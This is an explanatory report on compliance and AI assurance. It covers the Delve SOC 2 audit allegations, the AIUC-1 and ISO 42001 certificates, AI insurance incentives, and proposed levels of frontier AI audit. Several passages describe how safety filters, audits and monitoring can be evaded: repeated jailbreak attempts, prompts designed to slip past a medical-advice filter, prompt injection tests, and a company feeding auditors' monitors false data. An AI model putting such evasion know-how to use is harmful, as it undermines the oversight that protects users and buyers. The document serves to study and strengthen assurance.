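In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied that it issues reports or produces fake evidence. It said that it gives customers a draft to edit, that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report, and that customers can use their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve said similar wording is normal because most companies adopt a fixed set of controls, and that auditors had supplied the report templates. It also said the board minutes and policies were only starting points for customers to revise.

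Delve's reply is partly reasonable. Other compliance software also offers templates, and a startup with six employees doesn't need an original password policy. But the reply doesn't resolve the main problem. If the auditors supplied templates that already contained favorable test results, then the auditors wrote the conclusions too early instead of Delve. Delve's defense depends on what the auditors did between receiving a draft and signing it. Their working papers would show this, but neither side has published them.

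The company's tone soon changed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and offered every active customer a free penetration test and a new audit. These steps are sensible, and they aren't an admission that earlier reports were false. A new auditor can establish whether a startup's controls work now, but may be unable to tell whether they worked last year if nobody kept records.

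Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The Tech reported that in a video on April 3, the founders called the source "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". A theft wouldn't make the documents inaccurate, and Delve doesn't seem to dispute that the leaked file was genuine, since Kaushik called it "our audit tracking spreadsheet". But the company says DeepDelver chose screenshots selectively and took data out of context.

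Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways".

Lawsuits have followed a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Compliance Hub lists one, *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, that also names Delve as a defendant. WeMoral reports that a class action filed in California on April 21 accuses Delve of "sham security audits". Hausfeld, the law firm behind a suit filed there on that date, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that attackers reportedly got in through a weakness in LiteLLM, which is open-source software. To hold Delve responsible, the plaintiffs would presumably have to connect its work to the breach, which is difficult because companies with excellent audits get hacked too. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve, and no regulator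 has publicly announced a case against it.

### From the platform to the buyer

DeepDelver says that in every Type 2 draft, the auditor's results included a check that the company scanned its computers daily for missing security updates. But Delve's software usually asked employees just once to upload screenshots of their laptop settings. In an invented example of how such an error could be passed on, an AI startup with 20 employees wants to sell a note-taking tool to a hospital and needs a Type 2 report covering 90 days.

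First, the compliance platform collects one set of screenshots for each of the 20 laptops and marks the control as complete. Daily scans of 20 laptops over 90 days would have produced 1,800 results, so the platform has at most 20 of the records it needs. It could have caught the problem by requiring daily data before marking a daily control complete.

The auditor receives the screenshots and a draft that already contains the words "no exceptions noted". An auditor who designed an independent test might choose 25 combinations of laptop and date and ask for the scan from each. The startup would have almost nothing to hand over, so the auditor would have to report that the control had failed or that there wasn't enough evidence. If the auditor signs the draft instead, the hospital gets what appears to be an independent opinion on work that nobody did.

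Before the report goes out, the startup's management has to sign an assertion that the description is accurate. This is probably the easiest time to catch the error, because the person who sets up the laptops knows whether they have a scanner and only has to read the description before the chief executive signs. But the startup wants to close the sale and its software is showing green check marks, so the chief executive may sign without asking that person.

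Finally, the hospital receives the report. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never opened it and only recorded that the vendor had one. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals because it couldn't answer them properly. A hospital would learn more from last Tuesday's scan results than from another copy of the report.

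It could also find some errors just by reading closely. According to DeepDelver, Type 2 reports from Delve's usual auditor stated that they covered all five categories of the Trust Services Criteria, but the tests covered only security. In one draft, the cover had one audit firm's name, but the opinion had another firm's license number.

The only evidence for the daily scans is still 20 screenshots. The claim looks well checked because four organizations have handled it, but each relied on the one before. The hospital might not be able to blame the others if something goes wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed reports.

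Even a competent auditor's report can describe safeguards that the auditor didn't test. DeepDelver obtained a report that a more reputable firm had written for another Delve customer, with tests and conclusions specific to that company. The system description still included Delve's standard text, which described measures for secure remote access that the auditor hadn't tested. A buyer has to check that a safeguard in the description also appears among the controls the auditor tested.

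### The accountants' response

Accountants had worried about this market before DeepDelver's post. Members of an AICPA working group on SOC 2 warned in the Journal of Accountancy's February article on "fast and easy" reports that software vendors were promising results in weeks or even hours. Some vendors had built networks of audit firms, often small ones, that could sign large numbers of reports. One of the accountants, Terry O'Brien, said that any five reports from such a firm would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

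The group advised companies to ask how an audit firm chooses its samples and to check its size and staffing before hiring it. A firm with three accountants can't properly examine a thousand companies a year. The accountants also acknowledged that software can help. A tool that automatically pulls records from a client's systems can give an auditor better evidence than a folder of screenshots. The problem arises when the company that sells the tool also influences the audit.

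In April, the AICPA's ethics staff explained how this can happen. An auditor must be independent of the company under examination, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes arrangements with software providers that can threaten that independence:

- The provider sends the auditor most of its clients, so the auditor can't afford to annoy it.
- The provider sells the software and the audit as a package and sets the audit fee.
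- The contract fixes a deadline, whatever problems the auditor finds.
- The contract lets the provider sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
- The auditor has to pay the provider for access to the evidence.

None of these proves that an audit is bad. An auditor who gets many referrals may still report every failure, and the guidance allows safeguards that reduce a threat to an acceptable level. If no safeguard is good enough, the auditor has to turn the work down. Auditors are also responsible for how others advertise their services, so a software company can't promise a "clean audit" on their behalf.

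DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve includes some of these warning signs. Delve allegedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when it was about to lose the sale, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test to the package. It also told the customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. It is hard to see how $6,000 could cover 200 hours of a specialist's time as well as a thorough audit. DeepDelver says the customer got an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

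The AICPA's third step was aimed at peer review, in which accountants from one firm inspect another firm's work, normally every three years. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA sent reviewers an alert in May warning that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its audits suspiciously fast, for example, the reviewer may now need to compare several, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client, the audits are "nonconforming", meaning they didn't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

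Comparing a firm's reports is a good way to find copying, since a template can look sensible on its own. The method works better the more the firm copies. If all its reports come from a template, any two will reveal it. If half do, five reports picked at random will include at least two copies about 81% of the time. If only a tenth do, the chance falls to about 8%. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing suspicious reports, such as those the firm finished in a week.

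The AICPA planned to begin contacting the leaders of relevant peer reviews on June 1, and has a program in which specialists check the reviewers' conclusions. It is also considering a quality badge for audit firms. But peer review happens after the firm has signed its reports, when buyers may already have relied on them for years. A buyer can ask for the audit firm's latest peer review results, though a good result from 2024 wouldn't reflect the new guidance.

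None of the three articles names Delve, and the February warning shows that the AICPA's concern was wider than one company.

### Two clean reports on different things

Even with an independent auditor, real evidence and accurate test results, a SOC 2 report can leave out most of what a buyer wants to know about an AI product, because the Trust Services Criteria have no requirements specific to AI.

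Two hypothetical vendors sell software that summarizes doctors' appointments. Both have clean Type 2 reports that cover security for the same 12 months. The first vendor listed a control that requires staff to run a set of medical test cases and approve the results before they change the AI model. Its auditor picked 10 of the year's changes and found test results and an approval for each. The second vendor listed controls for its laptops, database and office network but none for changes to the model, so its auditor had no such control to test. The second vendor might still test every new model thoroughly, but a buyer can't learn that from its report.

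Even the first report shows only that someone ran the tests and approved the results. The hospital would still need the error rate, with the details missing from Pieces' advertising.

Adding the processing integrity category could help because it covers accuracy, but an auditor judges accuracy against what the vendor has promised its customers. If the vendor promises only that every recording will produce a summary, the auditor can check that none are missing without judging whether the summaries are true. A chatbot company could list its self-harm classifier as a control, and an auditor could check whether it ran all year. But the criteria don't specifically require the company to have a classifier or to measure how many cases it misses.

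Many AI products also run on another company's model, so the vendor sends data to a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The vendor's SOC 2 report can exclude the supplier's controls, leaving readers to rely on the supplier's own report. Two vendors with similar apps may exclude different systems, so one auditor may have examined the system that stores patients' recordings while the other examined only the app that sends them elsewhere.

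There is some confusion about whether SOC 2 criteria now cover AI. According to an account published in August by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, SOC 2 has no AI-specific criteria, while the accounting firm KPMG has mentioned forthcoming criteria that address AI. These statements are compatible, because an auditor can't have used forthcoming criteria for a report a buyer already has. The new criteria also may not apply to every SOC 2 report, since they could be optional or belong to a separate kind of examination.

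A buyer can check which edition of the criteria a SOC 2 report used by reading the auditor's opinion. The Delve drafts, for instance, cited the 2017 edition. For now, a vendor that wants an outsider to check AI-specific safeguards has to add them to its own list of controls or use a standard written for AI, such as AIUC-1 or the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

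## AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001: certificates written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers a particular AI agent, a system that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, with little human supervision. A vendor can hold either certificate without the other. If a clinic buys an agent from a company that has only the ISO certificate, the clinic knows that an outsider examined how the company manages its AI, but not whether anyone tested the agent.

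| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | An organization's system for managing AI, within a stated scope | A named agent |
| Who audits | A certification body | An audit firm |
| Who approves the auditor | An accreditation body, often a national one | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| Attacks on the live product | Not required | At least every three months |
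| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly checks | One year |

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for ISO 42001 certifiers. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), it adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. Those general rules bar a certifier from certifying a management system it has advised the company on. But unaccredited firms can still issue ISO 42001 certificates, so a buyer should check that the certifier is accredited for ISO 42001.

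### One safeguard under each standard

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to book appointments. Patients sometimes ask it how much of a medicine to take, and the vendor has a filter that is supposed to stop the agent from answering.

An ISO 42001 auditor would start with the vendor's paperwork, checking whether the company had identified dangerous medical advice as a risk, considered how it could affect patients, assigned someone to deal with it, tested the filter and reviewed the results. The auditor would then sample records to see whether staff had followed these procedures, but wouldn't have to send the agent any questions. The company sets its own targets, so if it decided that the filter should catch 80% of questions that could lead to dangerous advice, the auditor would mostly check that it had a process for choosing and monitoring that number.

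AIUC-1 is more specific. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the July 2026 release, which has 51 active requirements. One calls for safeguards against harmful outputs, including "high-risk advice", and suggests content filters and limits on recommendations in sensitive areas. An auditor could ask for the filter's configuration. Another requires outside experts to test the agent for harmful outputs at least every three months and to keep records of the results and any fixes. Tests of this safeguard would include asking the agent about doses in ways designed to get past the filter.

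Even so, a vendor can meet these requirements without knowing how often the filter misses a patient's question. AIUC lists measuring the filter's performance as something a vendor "may" do, not something it "should" do. Continuous monitoring across risk categories and flagging risky outputs for human review are also optional. The quarterly tests provide some evidence of effectiveness, but they use the testers' questions rather than a representative sample of patients' questions.

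The standard covers a self-harm classifier less directly, because its requirement on harmful outputs applies to what the agent writes, while the classifier detects signs of a crisis in what the user writes. The vendor could add failure to offer crisis help to its own list of risks, and AIUC-1 would then require quarterly tests for it. If the vendor left it off, the clinic might not learn of the omission from the certificate.

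### KPMG's certificate for aIQ Capture

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to get an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work, according to CFO Dive. It doesn't cover KPMG's other AI tools, although the firm also has an ISO 42001 certificate from November 2025.

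*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how a company normally gets certified. Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. The company first chooses an agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps fill them, then tests the agent with simulated attacks. Finally, the audit firm examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, so when the auditor examines a new safeguard, its record could be much shorter than the period a Type 2 SOC 2 report normally covers.

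KPMG published fewer details about its own case. It said that aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900 technical tests, covering areas such as hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. KPMG didn't name its audit firm, though Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, named its own, Schellman, when announcing its certificate. KPMG's announcement also omits the agent's underlying AI model, the test dates and the number of tests the agent failed.

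Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI for KPMG in the US, told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out minor ones, and it depends on how "critical" and "major" are defined, just as Pieces' hallucination rate depends on the definition of "severe". Tahirkheli also said the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

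The 900 tests provide less assurance than they may seem to. If 200 of them were about hallucinations and the agent passed them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for similar questions would be 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, an agent that conducts thousands of interviews could make many errors. But testers deliberately choose difficult questions, so the rate in ordinary interviews might be much lower.

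AIUC's help before the audit can make an agent safer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, chief executive Rune Kvist said that agents sometimes fail up to 25% of certain attacks in the first round of testing. He said the failure rates often fall by 90% after AIUC helps the company add safeguards, which would bring 25% down to 2.5%. But this means AIUC is grading a product it helped to fix. If the later tests resemble the earlier ones, the agent may also have improved less against new attacks than against the tested ones.

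### Zeltser's criticisms

One of cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser's objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. A vendor can therefore choose what to call an agent and which one to submit for certification. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July. Adding it to the standard would give vendors less freedom in what they call an agent, but a vendor could still submit its safest agent and advertise the certificate on its home page.

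A certificate's scope matters as much as the name of the agent on it. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says its certification involved 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its customers have built more than three million agents on its platform, and each can have its own instructions and connections to other software. ElevenLabs says these agents are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", so a customer still has to get its own certificate. AIUC also says that assessing the underlying model can't show whether a particular company has set up its agent properly.

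Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, and a strict firm may lose clients to one that promises a quick result. AIUC accredits these firms itself, whereas an independent body approves ISO certifiers. A firm can start under provisional accreditation, which Sensiba, an accounting firm, received while a "witness audit" was still under way.

Zeltser's most serious concern is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Each certificate brings AIUC business, and it could lose customers if it became known for denying certification.

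Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they wanted to sell, and could switch to a rival agency that offered a better grade. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed, and investors who had relied on those ratings lost money. AIUC-1 differs in that only AIUC issues the certificate, so a vendor can't switch to a more generous issuer, but it can still shop around for an audit firm or choose another standard.

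### Does insurance make AIUC careful?

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked, because if AIUC certifies a dangerous agent and the agent causes losses, its insurance business suffers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by two of the founders and a consultant to the company (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), cites the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped set up in Philadelphia in 1752. Insurers had to pay when houses burned down, so they rewarded safer buildings. Kvist told Fortune that agents that pass the audit could similarly get better insurance terms (Goldman 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The founders also argue that an insurer won't make its rules needlessly strict, because then nobody would buy its policies.

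The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by a company that sells AI security testing, cites media reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices the policies and earns a commission, while a partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims. AIUC may also get a bonus if losses are low.

Suppose a vendor pays $200,000 for a policy and AIUC keeps 15% as commission (these numbers are invented). If the agent causes $5 million in covered losses, AIUC's insurance partner pays the claim. AIUC might lose its bonus and perhaps its partner, but that would hurt much less than paying the claim. AIUC therefore has a real incentive to be careful, but a weaker one than the founders' argument suggests. The partner has a stronger incentive, but it may rely on AIUC's tests to judge the risk. Insurers have little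 data on losses from AI agents, and the founders propose using test results to make up for this. If those tests miss a weakness, both the certificate and the price of the insurance will be wrong. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence".

The insurer also has this incentive only for harms the policy covers. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), ElevenLabs bought the first policy based on AIUC-1, and the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't mention a maximum payout or any exclusions. An insurer that could lose $50 million on a policy has much more reason to investigate the agent than one that could lose $100,000.

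The terms of other policies vary widely. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* advertises cover for customers' financial losses from AI errors, for defamation, and for agents that make wrong decisions or fail to pass a problem to a human. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their ordinary policies while others are excluding AI. Professional liability policies often exclude bodily injury, which would be a large gap for an agent that gives medical advice. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong voting deadline, that person has no financial loss to claim, so the insurer has little reason to care about such errors even under a generous policy.

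Insurance will probably do least about the worst disasters. The founders acknowledge that private insurers may not be able to cover them, and point to nuclear power in the US, where the law requires operators to have insurance but limits their liability. AIUC-1 is also weaker here, because it requires vendors to "implement or document guardrails" against their AI helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind such requirements, because documents alone may satisfy them.

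A vendor can also get a certificate without buying insurance. KPMG's announcement mentions no policy for aIQ Capture. If there isn't one, AIUC faces no insurance claims over that agent, though a public failure would still damage AIUC's reputation.

### Joining AIUC-1 to SOC 2

On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

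Combining a Type 2 SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 makes sense because the report can show whether controls ran for a whole year, and AIUC-1 adds controls specific to AI. For example, AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide which changes to its AI system need approval, including a change of model, and to keep records of the approvals. The hypothetical medical software vendor whose clean SOC 2 report included no controls on model changes would have to add some to get an AIUC-1 certificate as well.

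"Comprehensive" still overstates what a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate cover together. Business risk doesn't include every harm to the public, and the SOC 2 report might cover the systems that host all of a vendor's products while the AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent. A buyer should check that both cover the product it is buying, and that the SOC 2 period includes the time since the vendor introduced its current model.

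The AICPA's involvement partly answers Zeltser's point that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. It doesn't remove the conflict between AIUC's roles unless someone else takes over running the tests or issuing the certificates. Peer review probably won't help much with that conflict, since it examines the work of accounting firms and AIUC isn't one.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's registry

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a list of controls for companies that build or use AI. Vendors answer questions about their own controls in a related questionnaire, AI-CAIQ, and the group publishes vendors' entries for buyers in its STAR registry. STAR for AI, the AI part of the program, includes both self-assessments and listings that depend on outside certification.

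A vendor's presence in the registry therefore doesn't show that an outsider has checked its answers, but the answers can still be useful. If a vendor states publicly that it tests its filter every month, a buyer can ask for last month's results, and the vendor could get into trouble with regulators if the statement is false.

The registry also accepts ISO 42001 certificates, and since June 2026 vendors with an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add a badge to their entries. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the badge as a way to find trustworthy providers and called its registry the "source of truth for trusted AI and Cloud". The Alliance was promoting its own scheme and is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1. The badge shows that the certificate exists, but it adds no evidence about the agent beyond what AIUC and the auditor had already collected.

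One certificate can also be used as evidence for another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check that technical safeguards are in place and, where relevant, to examine a provider's SOC 2 or ISO 42001 reports. This can save auditors a lot of work, but after the allegations against Delve, they should read those reports carefully before relying on them.

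### What European law requires

None of these certificates proves that a product complies with the European Union's AI Act. The act requires "high-risk" systems to go through a conformity assessment, but for most of them, including systems that screen job applicants, the company does this itself. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, which an outside body must assess unless the company has fully applied European standards written for the act. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the usual review for that product. A customer service chatbot normally needs no outside assessment.

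The European Commission wanted those standards by April 2025, but the first major draft, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until that October. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. Once the Commission officially recognizes a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO 42001 doesn't give companies that presumption, partly because it covers how a company manages its own risks, while the act is mainly about the risks a product creates for other people.

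Buyers have to read a certificate's title as well as its issuer's name. BSI, the British standards body, offers assessments of biometric systems under the AI Act and also advertises an AIUC-1 service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. So "assessed by BSI" could refer to a legal requirement or a voluntary one.

### What Heartland's certificate missed

AIUC-1 resembles the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, which also has named controls and independent assessors, and requires a yearly assessment and quarterly technical scans. These features are useful because a buyer can ask about a particular control, a repeat test can reveal that a safeguard has stopped working, and an outsider is less likely than the vendor to overlook a problem.

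Heartland Payment Systems, the card processor that defeated a shareholder lawsuit over its vague statements about security, had all of these protections. It passed its yearly assessment in April 2008. By then attackers had entered its corporate network through a flaw in a web form, and that year they reached the systems that processed payments. They stole the details of about 130 million cards.

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009. It also said that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of a breach. That record is weak evidence for the standard, because investigators who know how the attackers got in will nearly always find a rule that the company had broken. If every breached company is found noncompliant, no breach can count against the standard. AIUC could defend its certificates in the same way after an accident.

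One further difficulty with AI agents is how quickly they change. AIUC lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a different model version, new instructions and access to new tools. A vendor might make several of these between quarterly tests. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months. If a vendor switched its agent to the newer model the day after a test, its certificate could rest on tests of its previous model until the next round.

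Agents also don't always respond to the same request in the same way. One attempt shows whether a former employee's password still works. But if an agent gives in to a particular attack 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem, and one who tries it 50 times still has a 36% chance. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to repeat each attack many times, and a buyer should ask whether "900 tests" means 900 different attacks or 90 attacks repeated ten times.

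Finally, a safeguard can work as designed and still fail to prevent harm. The clinic's filter might check every reply and block every mention of a dose, but let the agent tell a patient with chest pain that the next free appointment is on Thursday. An auditor would find the filter switched on, and the quarterly tests would catch the problem only if they included a case like this.

The best evidence that AIUC-1 works would be a comparison of accidents and insurance claims between certified agents and similar uncertified ones. The comparison would have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification. AIUC's insurance business puts it in a good position to collect some of this data, though its partners would have to agree to publish it.

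## Frontier AI audits: how much an outsider would need to see

An outside examiner usually sees what the vendor chooses to submit. KPMG picked the agent for its AIUC-1 certificate, and a company that wants a SOC 2 report writes its own list of controls. An audit of the biology classifiers on Anthropic's public products in 2025 might well have had a good result, even though the same classifiers were off for 50,000 contractors. To find a gap like that, an auditor has to see parts of the company that the vendor may not think to show.

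In January 2026, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, and colleagues proposed much deeper audits for companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Brundage founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to promote such audits. He describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a kind of think tank that plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to become the industry's auditor.

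Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm. An audit could therefore cover a self-harm classifier, although the state laws on frontier AI don't normally cover one. But the proposal leaves out companies that only build products on somebody else's model, so a hospital buying note-taking software from such a company would still have to do its own check of the vendor.

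### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off; a little internal information | The company's documents match its practice, and it isn't hiding other systems |
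| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, record or decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
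| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Nobody has a method of cheating that the designers of the checks don't know about |

The authors called these cost estimates very uncertain. They described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

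The claim "A classifier screens every high-risk request" illustrates the differences. It means that the classifier checks all of these requests, but it could be true even if the classifier failed to catch some of them. The word "every" is the hardest part to verify.

At level 1, the auditor could send 1,000 dangerous requests through the API with the classifier on, then repeat them with it off. If the classifier blocks 960, the auditor can conclude that it exists and that the tested version stopped 96% of those requests. The evidence that it also runs for real customers is a written statement from the company.

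An auditor at level 2 has months, and can compare the classifier's logs with the traffic on a sample of days, repeat some of the company's own tests and interview the engineers who can switch the classifier off. The auditor also checks that customers are getting the same model by comparing statistical patterns in its answers. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the classifier ran on all the traffic sampled from the website, the apps and the API between March and June. This auditor might have found Anthropic's contractor gap, but only by asking about the contractors' platforms, which Anthropic had overlooked.

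At Level 3, the auditor no longer depends on the company's list of products. The auditor can examine anything, and a detailed account of what the company's chips are doing would reveal models running in places nobody had mentioned. Monitoring software raises an alarm when a setting changes. The auditor might conclude that the classifier has covered every known route to the model since January, apart from 40 minutes in May. With such monitoring, the eleven-month gap might have lasted a few days. A determined company could still feed the monitors false data.

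Level 4 is for people who think the company would try to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect data centers at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. The conclusion about the classifier could be the same as at level 3, but it would be reliable even if the company had tried to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think it might one day help to verify an agreement between the US and China. Most customers won't need that much certainty about a classifier.

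Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for small ones. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the state laws, would spend 0.12% of that revenue on a $600,000 audit and 1% on a $5 million one. But the authors acknowledge that a startup might give up on a product because it couldn't afford even a basic audit.

### Why one model isn't enough

An audit can describe one model accurately and still give a misleading picture of the company. Developers run many models, including internal research models and versions for particular customers, and the flagship product may have the best safeguards. Claude Fable, for example, has filters that Claude Mythos lacks.

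Safe parts can also add up to an unsafe whole. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to carry out an attack but answer ten harmless-looking questions in separate chats, and those answers together may provide the same help. A company can also guard its public service well but store its model weights where a thief could copy them.

The proposal therefore has auditors look at a company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. For the classifier, they would want to know who can turn it off, who finds out when that happens and whether anyone has the authority to delay a launch until the classifier works.

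Companies may reasonably worry that this much access will lead to leaks. An auditor who works for several rival developers is an attractive target for hackers. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through part of its systems it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

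Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive files on company premises, use monitored devices and divide the secrets among several people. Companies already take similar precautions before a merger, when a small "clean team" examines a competitor's confidential data. These measures make a serious leak less likely, but dividing the information makes it harder for any one auditor to notice that two facts don't fit together.

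### Findings that expire

An audit finding applies to a particular model with particular safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when any of those conditions changes. For instance, Anthropic changed Fable's biology filter to interrupt users less often. Under this proposal, an auditor who had just measured the old filter's miss rate would have had to withdraw the figure until someone tested the new filter.

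Some things need checking more often than others. Auditors could review what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and review training decisions or safeguards after each major release or serious incident. Software would have to monitor filter settings and the API continuously, because staff can change them in minutes.

Developers update their systems constantly, and the field has no agreed rule for when an update is large enough to need a new assessment. If every small change invalidated an audit's findings, few findings would stay valid for long. But letting developers decide which updates need a new assessment would allow them to call an inconvenient change minor.

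Outsiders can detect some changes by regularly sending a model the same prompts and looking for shifts in its answers. This may reveal that a company has altered the model's weights, but researchers have done little work on whether it can also reliably reveal a new filter or a change to the model's standing instructions.

### What outside evaluators usually get

Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing assessments at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those who could test a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some developers updated a model during a test or, when their servers were busy, switched to a weaker version without saying so. The contracts were mostly confidential. The researchers knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

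The survey counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It also had non-public material for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Evidence like this is good for judging whether a company's argument makes sense, but it can't show whether a filter was running on a given day.

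The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They think the field could cover most developers at the lower levels by recruiting academics, accountants and security testers, but couldn't yet audit everyone at the highest levels. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for those who follow good practice.

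Money has since become less of an obstacle. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Training people to know what to look for will probably take longer.

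### Four companies in one month

METR ran a more ambitious pilot soon after the proposal appeared. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models between February 16 and March 16. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally.

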